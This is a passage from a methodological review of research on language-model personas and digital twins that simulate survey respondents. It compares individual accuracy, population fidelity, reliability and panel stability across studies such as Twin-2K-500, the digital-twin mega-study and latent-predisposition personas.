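Low individual accuracy therefore doesn't refute the claim that invented personas are a good population sample. Wang's personas correlated with their own respondents at no more than 0.028, which is far below 0.21 but not as far below 0.044. Random variation made up 95 percent of the differences among personas from the same country, close to the figure of about 96 percent for ideal personas.

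Wang's personas still fell short. Their answers varied only about 60 percent as much as people's, and reduced variety raises this kind of correlation. With that spread and the right demographic averages, they would have reached a correlation of about 0.07. They reached 0.079 on the 22 questions where Wang labeled the ends of the scale in words, though R may be different there. The profiles also contained 20 facts rather than five, so the true limit is probably somewhat higher than these figures.

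Using the most common answer in each demographic group as a baseline has the same problem. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on 16 questions from the World Values Survey and found them 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that baseline. In the invented group above, an ideal persona is 14 points less accurate than the baseline, so a gap of this size doesn't by itself show that a model misrepresents the group.

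Chen and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They asked the models for the probability of each answer and checked how much probability the models gave to the person's actual answer. A persona that stated the true 60, 30 and 10 percent would do as well as the human data for its group. The models did worse, which is much better evidence that they misjudged the groups.

In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had three instruction-tuned models invent first-person biographies to fit real people's demographics, then answer questions about reducing income differences and about AI tools. They compared the models' answers with those of the matched people using weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.036 to 0.171 with the biographies and from 0.052 to 0.170 with demographics alone.

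The algebra predicts this, since a story written from someone's demographics contains no further information about them. But the stories also did poorly on the population test, which suits them better. They brought the distribution of answers closer to people's than demographics alone did in only three of nine comparisons, including those from a third task on spotting false headlines. The Berkeley group would object that tuned models wrote these stories, and its own stories, which base models wrote from open prompts, may do better.

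Ye and colleagues' own method raised kappa on the questions about AI tools to between 0.31 and 0.40. It gives each persona extra traits that published studies link to the outcome, and sets those traits by a random draw based on the respondent's demographics. They say the added traits recover meaningful differences between people. But a trait drawn this way can't add any information about a particular respondent beyond their demographics, so the gain must come from better use of the background facts.

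Personas that fit a population well don't necessarily match particular people. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used 100 real answers per question to measure how far simulated averages were off, then corrected the averages. For personas based on people's earlier answers, the average error fell from 51 to 5 percent. The correction didn't change the individual simulated answers, so the personas matched their respondents no better than before. Adding the simulated answers to the human ones improved precision about as much as adding 7 percent more respondents would have.

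Accuracy for individuals and accuracy for the overall distribution of answers can move in opposite directions. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), giving a model more of each person's profile raised individual accuracy on a question about immigration, but the model also chose "quite good" more often, which moved the distribution further from the real one. On a question about media use, a fuller profile brought the distribution closer to the real one but lowered individual accuracy.

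### What defenders still have to show

The Berkeley researchers can reply that they aim to simulate populations and possible people, not particular individuals. In their study of economic games, Moon and colleagues write that one backstory may represent "a range of possible individuals."

This is a good reply, since a persona that barely correlates with its matched respondent can still belong to a perfect sample. But accepting it means giving up the strongest of the three claims, that the stated values are those of an identified person. Moon and colleagues were less clear about this in the 2024 Anthology paper, where they said a representative persona should give answers similar to its human counterpart's but compared only distributions.

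A simulation that is claimed to represent a population has to match it within groups as well as overall. Suppose a population has equal numbers of women and men, and 70 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men favor a policy. A simulation that reverses the two figures still gets the overall 50 percent right. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes three simulated populations that all reproduce a survey's overall distribution exactly but differ in how well they reflect its groups. In terms of the equation, defenders of the claim need to show that m(D) is right for each group and that U′ varies as much as U does.

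Individual answers can help test m(D) without penalizing variety. A researcher could match each respondent with many different stories and average the personas' answers, so that their individual differences tend to cancel out. If R is 0.21, the correlation for ideal personas rises from 0.044 with one story per respondent to 0.12 with ten and 0.19 with a hundred. Running one story a hundred times wouldn't be enough, because that narrator's peculiarities would stay in the average. A correlation that stayed near zero would show that the stories misrepresent how demographics relate to opinions.

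Defenders who claim to simulate possible people also have to show that each persona's answers form a combination a real person might give. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares the correlations between simulated answers with those in a human survey. It sets a floor for this comparison by shuffling answers to remove the correlations, and a ceiling by comparing two halves of the human sample. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) notes that most earlier tests examined one question at a time, so they couldn't check whether personas cover the combinations of answers that real respondents give.

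In 2024, Moon and colleagues called their evidence preliminary. They listed harder tests for later work, including whether personas' attitudes change over time as people's do and whether a model can predict actions as well as stated intentions.

The right test also depends on what information the model will be given in use. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) recommends choosing which respondents, topics and survey waves to hold back according to the intended use. A researcher filling gaps in a panel can give the model each person's earlier answers and score it on later ones. A good score on that test would be misleading for a product that will start from demographics alone.

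## Whether personal detail beats demographics

A digital twin is supposed to answer as one particular person. The largest test comparing twins built from hundreds of someone's answers with twins built from age, sex and party found almost no difference in accuracy. Skeptics conclude from such results that the model portrays a type of person rather than the individual. But Park and colleagues found that interviews and survey answers together beat a demographic profile by more than 12 percentage points.

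Both results are probably right. The twins had to predict very different things, and the two teams measured success differently.

### Five hundred answers from 2,058 people

The interviews that Park and colleagues collected are private, so other researchers can't build twins from them. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a public alternative collected by a team at Columbia University. Between January and March 2025, 2,058 US adults answered four waves of questions, which took nearly two and a half hours in total. The first three waves together had 500 questions: 14 on demographics, 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences, and 88 that repeated classic experiments on biases in judgment and asked whether participants would buy 40 products at given prices. The fourth wave repeated those 88 questions to measure how consistently participants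 answered them.

The twins received everything except the 88 questions, which they had to predict. With GPT-4.1 mini they scored 71.7 percent, while random answers scored 59.2 percent and the same people scored 81.7 percent on the retest. That is 88 percent of the retest score, but the scoring gives partial credit for near misses, and random answers would reach 72 percent on that scale. The twins closed a little over half of the gap between random answers and the retest. Other models, other ways of formatting the answers and some fine-tuning all gave scores between 67.9 and 71.9 percent.

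Toubia and colleagues didn't test twins given only demographics, so their study can't show whether the personal answers mattered. Some errors suggested that the model's own tendencies outweighed those answers. In one question, people could choose a vaccine with a 5 percent risk of death to protect against a flu that kills 10 percent of those who catch it. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, but only 4 percent of the twins did.

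### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies between April and June 2025, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The studies covered topics including hiring algorithms, misinformation, online privacy, luxury goods and income redistribution. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, then had GPT-4.1 act as each participant's twin and answer the same questions.

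| What the model received | Accuracy (with partial credit) | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows is not statistically significant. The extra answers did help the twins rank people from low to high, but the correlation is still low at 0.197. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. (The correlation is above zero even with no personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question.) The twins also estimated averages poorly, missing the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which is roughly the error to expect from asking only ten people.

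Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. The first is insufficient individuation, where the twins stay too close to the model's default answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given all 500 answers differed on average by 0.175 from the no-information persona and by 0.252 from the people they represented. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

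The second is stereotyping. The same twins differed from the demographics-only personas by just 0.132. In a study of fees and surcharges, liberal participants supported more regulation than conservatives did, but the twins exaggerated how much liberals supported it.

Third, Peng and colleagues found representation bias, with twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Fourth, they found ideological bias. Twins were more likely than people to say that others can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of algorithms in hiring.

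The last is hyper-rationality, which covers knowing too much as well as reasoning too well. Twins answered factual questions about fees almost perfectly. They also tended to reproduce famous findings whether or not the participants did. Participants were more likely to choose a green energy plan when it was the default, but the default made no difference to their choice about organ donation. The twins showed a strong default effect for organ donation, the subject of a well-known 2003 paper, and none for energy.

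The distances are weaker evidence for the first two distortions than they look. Two personas produced by one model share its tendencies, while a real answer also reflects moods, slips and much that no questionnaire covers. If the 500 answers contain little information about a question, even the best prediction will be closer to the demographic average than to what the person said. So the distances don't show whether the model ignored useful information or had none.

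### The same tests with interviews

Park and colleagues repeated several of these tests with 200 of their own participants, using questions from the General Social Survey. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only a person's demographic profile, its answers matched those it gave with no information about anyone 75 percent of the time, and matched the real person's answers 61 percent of the time. When it had the interview and survey answers, it matched its no-information answers 64 percent of the time and the real person's answers 73 percent of the time. Retest agreement was 80 percent.

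Personal detail therefore moved the answers away from the model's defaults and toward the individual's. Park and colleagues describe their 75 and 61 percent as a replication of the mega-study's result. But Peng and colleagues found the problem in twins given 500 answers, while Park and colleagues found it only in personas given little personal detail, so they disagree about whether more detail fixes it.

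Park and colleagues tested for stereotyping by checking whether a persona agreed more often with the person it was based on or with a persona built from five demographic facts about that person. Personas built from people's short descriptions of themselves agreed more often with the demographic persona, by 15.6 points. Those built from a two-hour interview and a long survey agreed more often with the person, but by only 3.6 points (95 percent interval 1.1 to 6.1).

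Rich inputs also made accuracy more even across some groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7 for education and from 3.7 to 2.6 for income, but grew from 2.7 to 3.9 for religious attendance. Neither kind of persona leaned noticeably toward one party's answers. The test measured only left-right bias, so these personas may still share the favorable view of technology that Peng and colleagues found.

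### How close the answers are to the question

The best explanation for the disagreement is that Park and colleagues gave the model information closer to what it had to predict. They predicted views on politics, religion and family from an interview that covered those subjects and from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues used personality scales and reasoning tests to predict, among other things, how people would value a luxury product with a digital certificate.

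Peng and colleagues provide good evidence for this explanation. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on some participants' answers to each new question and tested them on the rest. Even with all 500 earlier answers and training data from as many as 650 people, the trees' predictions correlated with people's answers at less than 0.29. Using the full answers instead of demographics made the trees only marginally more accurate, as it did with the twins.

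This makes it harder to conclude that a twin isn't modeling the person just because it predicts no better than a demographic profile. If a method trained on hundreds of other people can't predict much from the same 500 answers, the answers are probably part of the problem. A language model could still do better than the trees, because it could use general knowledge that 650 people's data would not reveal. In practice, the twins' correlations were about as high as those of trees trained on 180 people, which is fairly impressive for a method that was given nobody's answers to the new questions.

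The mega-study also includes a case where personal detail helped a lot. In one study, participants rated how much they felt a lack of control. The twins' ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.105 when the twins were given demographics and 0.555 when they were given the full set of answers. That set included long questionnaires on anxiety and depression, which are plausibly related to feeling out of control.

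In Park and colleagues' economic games, the interviews and surveys didn't help more than demographics did. Even with the same people, model and input, whether personal detail beat demographics depended on the question.

Two newer studies also test the closeness explanation. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the 2023 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. They held back 183 randomly chosen questions and gave three open models each person's answers to up to 766 others, 38 of them demographic. They removed near-duplicates, but a random split still leaves many related questions on both sides, so the closeness explanation predicts a clear benefit from personal detail. As predicted, giving the models all the answers instead of only the demographic ones raised accuracy by an average of 5.2 points and the correlation by about 0.22.

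The German demographic baseline was also harder to beat because it included 38 facts, compared with 14 in the mega-study and five in Park and colleagues' profile. So a weak baseline can't fully explain why personal detail sometimes beats demographics.

Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German answers give a model more information about individuals than the personality and reasoning tests in Twin-2K-500 do. That may be true, but the questions to be predicted also differed, and their study can't separate the effects of these two differences. The study is also weak evidence about values, because only about seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about things like work, housing, income and migration.

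Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied political attitudes in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a telephone survey conducted after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three open models each respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, then asked the models to predict the respondent's answers to 14 others. The models had not seen those 14 questions, but each question was related to at least one of the 28. For example, the models predicted trust in the executive branch partly from answers about trust in other institutions.

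| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographics | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3, demographics and 28 answers | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss, demographics and 28 answers | 51.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, demographics and 28 answers | 52.1% |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% |

Demographics were almost useless here, while a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) gained more than 11 points from the personal answers. The best language model gained about half as much. The forest had an advantage because it was trained on roughly 960 other people's answers to the same question. The language models had a smaller advantage because the prompt stated how the whole sample had answered, so they could have matched the first row by copying the most common answer. Ku and colleagues didn't run a language model on demographics alone, so we can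 only infer from the regression's poor result that the 28 answers helped these models.

Averaged over the three models, accuracy was highest, at 67 percent, on which party would best improve welfare, and lowest, at 23 percent, on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China. Ku and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely each attitude is tied to party. If they are right, the models may have done well on the welfare question because the demographic facts included party identification, and personal detail may have added little.

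The answer scales also explain part of the ranking. The three lowest scores were all on questions with an 11-point scale, where an exact match is hard. One of them asked how much people like the governing party, which is surely a partisan attitude, and the models averaged only 30 percent on it.

The scale doesn't fully explain the result on sovereignty, because the random forest got 56 percent of those answers right. Ku and colleagues tentatively suggest that safety training makes models hedge on a sensitive subject. But when they removed it, one model's accuracy fell from 28 to 19 percent and another's rose from 12 to 19 percent. Two of the three models also gave answers that were more spread out than people's, which doesn't look like hedging toward the middle. The personas did worst on the question that most divides Taiwanese politics, even though the prompt contained the information needed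 to do much better.

### Whether a better model would help

The choice of model matters less. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a DeepSeek model and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. None beat plain GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, which reached a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, did worse.

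In Park and colleagues' study, personal detail also helped GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, about as much as it helped Claude Opus 5.5, although GPT-4o's demographic personas scored below the modal baseline. Running a model as strong as Claude Opus 5.5 on the mega-study's questions would still be worthwhile, since the data are public.

Models differ in how well they use personal answers. In Taiwan, given the same 28 answers, Qwen 3.5 beat the most common answer by more than five points, while Gemma 3, a model of the same size, beat it by only one. Qwen 3.5 also did slightly better than gpt-oss, which is over four times as large. Ku and colleagues think Qwen's stronger training in Chinese helped.

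The form of the personal detail can matter as much as the model. Kinzinger and Hartmann gave models either a person's exact questions and answers or a narrative summary of them. With all the information included, every model was more accurate when given the exact answers, by as much as 9.8 points. One German participant, asked whether she gets annoyed when others take attention away from her, had chosen "does not apply at all," the lowest of six options. The summary said only that she does not get annoyed, which could equally describe someone who chose the second-lowest option.

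Summaries can keep this information. In the mega-study, summaries a tenth as long as the full answers did about as well, but they kept numerical scores and included each person's rank relative to others.

### What accuracy can hide

Peng and colleagues use an example to show how correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas give 3 for both, and full twins give 3 and 5. Each method is off by one point per person, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

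When correlations are low, a real gain in personal information barely changes accuracy. The following estimate is original arithmetic. If answers follow a bell curve and predictions are as good as their correlation r with the answers allows, then

average miss ∝ √(1 − r²)

Raising r from 0.145 to 0.197 shrinks the average miss by 0.9 percent. In the mega-study the average miss with demographics was 0.254, so accuracy should rise from 0.746 to about 0.748, which is what happened. The twins weren't ideal predictors, so the exact match is partly luck. But the estimate shows that the two headline results are compatible, and that accuracy was a poor measure of the benefit of personal detail. Even a correlation of 0.29, which the decision trees failed to reach, would raise accuracy only to about 0.754.

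The German results show the same contrast on a larger scale. These are the figures for the two better models when they received exact answers and reasoned before responding:

| Input | Qwen 3 accuracy | Qwen 3 correlation | Gemma 4 accuracy | Gemma 4 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 demographic facts | 0.717 | 0.299 | 0.748 | 0.362 |
| Plus a quarter of the other answers | 0.707 | 0.359 | 0.705 | 0.337 |
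| Plus half | 0.735 | 0.468 | 0.755 | 0.454 |
| Plus three quarters | 0.753 | 0.565 | 0.772 | 0.542 |
| Plus all | 0.767 | 0.590 | 0.788 | 0.502 |

Qwen's correlation nearly doubled while its accuracy rose by five points. More detail didn't always help, though. The first 182 answers made both models less accurate, and Gemma's correlation fell when it received the last quarter. Researchers who compared demographics with a moderately detailed profile could therefore have concluded that personal detail makes models less accurate.

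Counting near misses as correct also hides differences. In Taiwan, the random forest beat the demographic regression by 11 points on exact matches, but by only five points (88.2 percent against 83.1) when answers one step away also counted. Gemma 3 had the fewest exact matches of the three language models but the most answers within one step.

Averaging over many easy questions has a similar effect. Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted their questions by how well Qwen 3 did with no information about the person. On the easiest third, the model was already right about nine times in ten with demographics alone, and giving it all the person's other answers raised accuracy by 2.2 points. On the hardest third, where people more often depart from the usual answer, those answers raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

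## Whether personas hold and change their answers as panel members do

Someone who says in March that immigration is good for the country will probably say so again in April, but perhaps not in two years. If a persona's stated values are those of a real person, they should stay the same or change as that person's do. Researchers can check this with panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly.

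Researchers can compare personas with panel members in three ways, each of which needs different evidence. They can ask a persona the same question twice and see whether it gives the same answer as often as people do. With two waves of data, they can build a persona from someone's earlier answers and score it against their later answers. They can also look at which people changed their answers and see whether the personas of those people changed in the same way.

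A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. A program that always copied each person's last answer would predict later answers well, because people mostly give the same answer again, but it would never predict a change. Personas that answered at random in the right proportions would match published polls but fail all three tests.

Anthology's results on three Pew waves are not a panel test, because Moon and colleagues scored each wave by itself and followed nobody from one to the next. The waves were also questionnaires on different subjects. Some people may have answered more than one, since *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) notes that members of this panel may recur across waves.

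### Why people contradict themselves

People give different answers to the same question on different days either because they have changed their minds or because, with their views unchanged, they misread the question, wavered between two options or ticked the wrong box. Researchers call the second kind of difference measurement error.

Political scientists have long disagreed about how much of the instability in people's survey answers reflects a lack of real opinions and how much is measurement error. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people's political opinions are only loosely connected, and that only the politically engaged have consistent ideologies. One reading of unstable answers is that they are "non-attitudes," which people with no real view give more or less at random. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that part of the instability is measurement error, so people's opinions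 are steadier than their answers. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) draw on this debate in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*.

If the errors are unrelated to the opinions and to each other, simple algebra shows why the two are hard to tell apart:

correlation(first answer, second answer) = reliability × stability

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in opinion. Stability is the correlation between people's opinions on the two dates. A correlation of 0.72 between their answers could come from a reliability of 0.8 and a stability of 0.9, or the reverse.

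A third wave can separate reliability from stability, if reliability stays the same and people's latest changes don't depend on their earlier ones. If reliability is 0.8 and stability between neighboring waves is 0.9, answers correlate at 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9) between neighboring waves and at 0.648 (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) between the first and third. Multiplying the two neighboring correlations and dividing by the correlation between the first and third waves gives the reliability (0.72 × 0.72 / 0.648 = 0.8).

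That works for a group, but measuring how a single person changes takes more data. In *Beyond Shared Thresholds*, Baldzuhn, Mangold and Klein (2026) fitted a model that separates people's attitudes from the noise in their answers. They used data from a German panel that asked about refugees, political institutions and the energy transition over 12 or 13 rounds. In simulations based on those data, a few rounds were enough to estimate people's attitudes fairly well, but estimating how quickly each person's attitudes tend to change took more rounds.

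A persona is simpler, because nothing happens to it between two runs of the same prompt. Any difference between its answers is noise, so its reliability is

reliability = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance within personas)

The variance between personas measures how much their average answers differ, and the variance within personas measures how much one persona's answers vary when a researcher repeats the question. Reliability is the between-persona share of the total variance. Suppose half the personas average 2 on a five-point scale and half average 4, so the variance between them is 1. If the variance within each persona is also 1, reliability is 0.5. If the two groups average 2.5 and 3.5 instead, reliability falls to 0.2, although each persona's answers vary no more than before. Low reliability can therefore mean that individual personas answer inconsistently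 or that the personas are too much alike.

### A ten-day panel

Bang and colleagues compared the reliability of personas and people on three US surveys. In the most useful one here, 622 online participants answered 14 political questions, on topics such as climate, taxes and veterans' care, and most answered them again ten days later. The researchers built several kinds of persona for these respondents and ran them on two open instruction-tuned models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B. They divided each persona's reliability by the correlation between people's answers in the two waves, so 1 means as reliable as people. This benchmark is a little lenient, because some people really did change their minds in ten days.

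People moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other within ten days in 8.1 percent of cases, averaged across questions. On Qwen, the standard kinds of persona switched sides in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of cases, although they had no reason to change their answers.

Both of a persona's answers come from the same set of probabilities, so about as many personas switch from support to opposition as the other way. The totals barely move, so poll percentages would not reveal the switching. But a researcher who used the simulated panel to study people who change their minds would be studying random variation.

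The noise also makes the correlations between personas' opinions on separate issues look more like those of real people. These correlations are usually too strong, and several common remedies weaken them. The table shows each method's error in reproducing the human correlations, first in normal use and then after the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently.

| Personas on Qwen | Reliability (people = 1) | Correlation error | Correlation error when consistent |
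|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 0.52 | 1.65 | 2.54 |
| Profile, higher temperature | 0.34 | 1.48 | – |
| Profile, told to avoid the party line | 0.44 | 1.52 | 2.24 |
| Profile with first-person description | 0.33 | 1.51 | 2.51 |
| Profile with life story | 0.43 | 1.46 | 2.29 |
| Anthology | 0.59 | 1.87 | – |
| Two human samples | 1.00 | 1.10 | – |

Among the personas, those given a life story have the lowest error, 1.46, but they are less than half as reliable as people. When they answer as consistently as people do, their error rises to 2.29, above the plain profile's original 1.65, so the apparent improvement came mostly from random answers.

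Random variation in answers weakens every correlation between questions. If two questions have the same reliability, the correlation between single answers equals the correlation between the personas' average positions multiplied by that reliability. If the average positions correlate at 0.6, which is far too strong, and the reliability is 0.4, single answers will correlate at only 0.24. A researcher who checks correlations without repeating any questions could mistake these personas for a realistic public.

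These results are weaker evidence against the Berkeley group's method than they seem. The life stories were about 120 words long, and the model wrote them to fit each respondent's demographics. They were therefore closer to the "primed" stories that Moon and colleagues used for comparison. Even the Anthology personas that Bang and colleagues used differed from the Berkeley group's originals. No base version of these models was available, and the tuned versions responded to "Tell me about yourself" by describing themselves as AIs, so Bang and colleagues asked for the voice of a randomly chosen American adult. They also generated 400 stories instead of 10,000 and left out the list of demographic facts that originally followed each story.

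It is unclear whether base models would do better. Their answers are usually more spread out, which could lower reliability. The Berkeley group's theory also predicts that some answers will switch, since running a persona again can produce a different author.

The instability also varies by model. On Gemma, every kind of persona except Anthology switched sides less often than people did, and the plain demographic profile had a reliability of 0.98. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which answered all the questions in one reply, was at least as consistent as people with every kind of persona tested. With a demographic profile, its reliability was 1.38 times the human figure, so it lacked the ordinary inconsistency of human respondents. Bang and colleagues conclude that the low reliability applies to the open models, whose answer probabilities they read directly.

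The researchers' own processing adds some of the noise. After running the personas, they adjusted the answers to match the shares of Democrats, independents and Republicans who chose each option. If half of the Democratic personas answer 7 but only 30 percent of real Democrats do, the adjustment gives each persona that answered 7 a 40 percent chance of a lower answer, so the same persona can answer 7 one time and 6 the next. Without this step, the researchers could make every kind of persona as consistent as people, but on Qwen the correlation errors at that level of consistency were much worse.

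### Giving each persona settled views

Bang and colleagues address this by making personas differ from one another in lasting ways. They build these "latent-predisposition personas" in four steps.

First, a random draw gives each persona some traits beyond its demographics. One is political engagement, which is high for 25 percent of personas, medium for 35 percent and low for 40 percent. The draw also sets how important each of six values, such as tradition and security, is to the persona, and where it stands on each issue relative to others who share its politics. One example persona is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, is somewhat more conservative than like-minded people on climate and is noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. The draw follows Converse, so highly engaged personas never depart from their party's line in this way, while those with low engagement usually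 do. The prompt states all these traits in ordinary sentences.

The model then reads the persona and a question, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each answer.

Next they sharpen these probabilities by raising each to the power of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and rescaling them to add up to 1. A persona that would have chosen between two answers with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent now chooses between them with probabilities of 94 and 6 percent. Its chance of giving the same answer when asked twice rises from 52 to 88 percent.

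The last step is the adjustment to the published shares for each party.

On Qwen, these personas switched sides in 7.4 percent of cases, close to the human rate of 8.1 percent. Their reliability was 0.95 of the human level, and their correlation error was 1.68. When Bang and colleagues compared all the methods at 0.9 of human reliability, the best older method had an error of 2.15. The new personas had the lowest error at that level in all six combinations of open model and survey, but on one survey their lead over the best rival could have been due to chance with both models.

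The prompt's content matters, not just its length. When the researchers replaced the predispositions with hobbies and daily routines in the same format, the error rose to 2.10. Without the sharpening, reliability fell to 0.54. Qwen itself contributed surprisingly little. When the researchers left the random deviations out of the prompt and instead applied them as numerical adjustments to the plain profile's answers, the error was 1.74 at 0.9 of human reliability, compared with 1.65 for the full method. The same shortcut hardly helped on Gemma.

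This fix applies only to simulated populations. The deviations, like the traits that Ye and colleagues drew at random, carry no information about a particular respondent. Bang and colleagues say they don't aim to match individuals.

The method also has practical limits. The researcher has to name every issue in advance, and stating deviations on three issues did not help with two that the prompt left out. The method also needs published results for the target population, preferably broken down by party. Sharpening isn't possible with many commercial models because they don't provide answer probabilities. On GPT-6.1-Sol, telling personas not to follow the party line gave a lower correlation error (1.91 against 2.22) when the researchers matched results within each party.

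The repair also does not make personas change their answers as people do. On Gemma, the new personas switched sides in 0.4 percent of cases, a twentieth of the human rate. Bang and colleagues write that modeling genuine opinion change is beyond the scope of their work.

### Stability over a long conversation

Some simulations have a persona talk at length before asking it any questions. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas last, using descriptions of people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. Seven models played each persona, filled in a 12-item symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36, and wrote about a day at work. Three of the seven also rated the symptoms visible in each text, without seeing the persona descriptions. On a sample of 20 texts, their ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

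The questionnaire scores were steady across separate conversations. Repeated runs of the high-symptom persona averaged 29.0 with a standard deviation of 2.6, and the assigned persona accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores. This is a much easier test than Bang and colleagues' panel because the prompt described the symptoms that the questionnaire asked about, while a political persona has to answer many questions its prompt doesn't cover. The researchers also chose personas that were very different from one another, which raises the between-persona share of variance at any given level of noise.

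In 18-turn conversations with a neutral listener, the personas' questionnaire scores stayed almost the same from turn 6 to turn 18. But raters' scores for the symptoms they could see in the conversation fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. The decline varied by model. For the high-symptom persona, it was 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

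So a persona can keep describing itself the same way while behaving less and less like its description. This is partly reassuring for a study of stated values, because the stated answers stayed stable. But asking a persona about itself again at the end of a long simulation won't reveal whether its behavior has drifted.

### Predicting answers from a later wave

Researchers can test a digital twin on answers the person gave after the twin's input was collected. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* with the LISS panel, a long-running survey of Dutch households recruited by random sampling. In the main test, they sampled 500 people and built each persona from 34 background facts and the person's answers to one-off surveys before 2023. Three models then predicted the person's 2023 answers to the panel's recurring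 core questionnaires on subjects such as health, work, religion and politics.

| What the model received | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 47.8% | – | – |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| The same, plus similarly worded earlier questions and answers | 52.9% | 53.6% | 51.0% |
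| The same, plus earlier questions and answers with similar meaning | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

Giving GPT-5.4 everything the researchers knew about a person raised its individual accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with giving it no information about them. Background facts accounted for more than half of that gain.

The personas did better as a population. Jia and colleagues found that personal information moved the simulated distribution of answers much closer to the human one, especially for questions about family, politics and values, and religion. They found this for distributions, not for individuals. Accuracy for individuals was lowest on questions where people differ most and for people with unusual patterns of answers.

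Jia and colleagues also sorted the respondents into clusters with similar answers, did the same for the personas, and compared the two groupings. Respondents who answered alike mostly didn't have personas that answered alike. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.011 or less in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and input. The exception was Claude with similarly worded questions, at 0.133.

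The task was harder than a panel researcher would need to make it. The core questionnaires repeat, so many respondents had probably answered the same questions in earlier years, but the personas' input included only answers to one-off surveys. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts across subjects and time, but not whether it adds predictive value beyond a person's own previous answer.

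In Park and colleagues' agent bank, people's first answers predicted the ones they gave two weeks later 11 points more accurately than the interview personas did. Looking up an old answer also costs nothing, but it only works for questions the person has already answered. A persona could still be useful in a panel for answering new questions, which is what the agent bank is for, or for predicting how people's answers will change.

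### Telling the model what has happened

To predict how people's answers change, a model has to respond to the date and events. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested this on COVID-Dynamic, a panel study that surveyed people in 16 waves during the pandemic. They built digital twins from people's survey answers and varied what the prompt said about the time. Some prompts gave the date, some described the state of the pandemic or recent events, and others gave a past date or made-up events.

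Changing what the prompt said about the time made little difference. For the tenth wave, the accuracy of Gemma-4-31B stayed between 0.784 and 0.788, and two other models varied about as little. Giving correct dates and news didn't consistently help across all the waves. The models had usually processed the information, because they could report the date and events when the researchers checked.

One model, gpt-oss-120b, did worse with past dates and made-up events, scoring between 0.736 and 0.749. False information about the time could evidently mislead it.

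Zhang and Ma interpret the result as a sign of limited sensitivity to time, which is plausible, but accuracy is an imprecise measure of that sensitivity. If most people gave much the same answers throughout the pandemic, even a model with perfect knowledge of events would gain little accuracy from being given the date. Scoring only the answers that changed between waves would test this better.

A persona's answers can also change because the underlying model has changed, which has no equivalent in human panel members. Vaid and Whillans (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* that companies update their models without announcement, so a simulated panel may shift between waves for this reason.

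### Predicting who changes

Several experiments have measured how answers change within a single sitting, where the researcher knows what might have caused the change. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in soccer and weight-loss drugs. Each participant read three Reddit comments on each topic and then answered again. Six models were given the same comments, along with the person's demographics, personality scores and first answer, and predicted the second answer.

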